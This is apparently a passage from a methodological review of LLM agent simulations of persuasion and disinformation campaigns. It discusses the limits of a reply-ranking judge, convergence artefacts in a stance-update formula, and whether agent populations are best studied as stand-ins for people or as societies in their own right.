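On new discussions with at least one successful reply, the judge ranked a successful one first 39% of the time. Most discussions have five to ten replies, so this is clearly better than guessing, but the top-ranked reply was still usually wrong. In its worst mistakes, the judge often ranked long, careful analyses above short, direct replies. For instance, one person who doubted that Russia was a serious threat to the West changed their mind after a single sentence about Putin's ability to destroy the United States, but the judge ranked several paragraphs on NATO and the Cold War higher.

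The human data also have no effect on the direction of change. Because $w$ is never negative, a message can only move a reader towards its author's stance, however bad the argument. Burmester reports that agents moved quickly at first and then converged, approaching the fixed stance of the campaign accounts. The formula would produce much the same pattern with invented weights, so the convergence is not evidence about people. The judge affects how fast stances change and how much the effects of messages differ. Those differences are hard to establish with only three runs per condition, all using the same simulated people for a given topic. People who ask strangers to change their mind are also probably more open to persuasion than people scrolling through a feed.

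### Stand-ins for people or societies in their own right

Using agents as stand-ins for people makes sense partly because researchers cannot ethically expose a town to a disinformation campaign, and because simulations let them try out hypotheses cheaply before testing any on people. When agents started with real people's stances, five of the six models in Pohl and colleagues' study showed no significant bias in the average stance after one round of reading, so a short simulation that starts from survey data might give a useful first estimate of an average shift. The evidence is much weaker for what researchers studying campaigns most want to know, such as whether a population will polarize or a false belief will last, because those outcomes depend on variances and on many rounds.

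The other position is that agent populations are worth measuring for their own sake. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues note that social networks populated by language models, such as Moltbook, already exist outside the laboratory. In a study of how a falsehood spreads there, excessive conformity is a finding about the population rather than an error in imitating people. It may even be the most important finding, since agents that follow their neighbours too readily could be easy to mislead. Researchers can then study properties such as the coupling gain without a human benchmark.

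This second position removes the need for human data, but the problems of instruments and design remain. A finding about one model may not apply to its successor, and the agents in the experiment have to resemble the ones in use. Most of the simulations described so far fail this condition because their agents are prompted to act as people. An agent prompted to act as a white man from New Jersey aged between 45 and 54 may be a poor substitute both for such a man and for an agent with no assigned persona.
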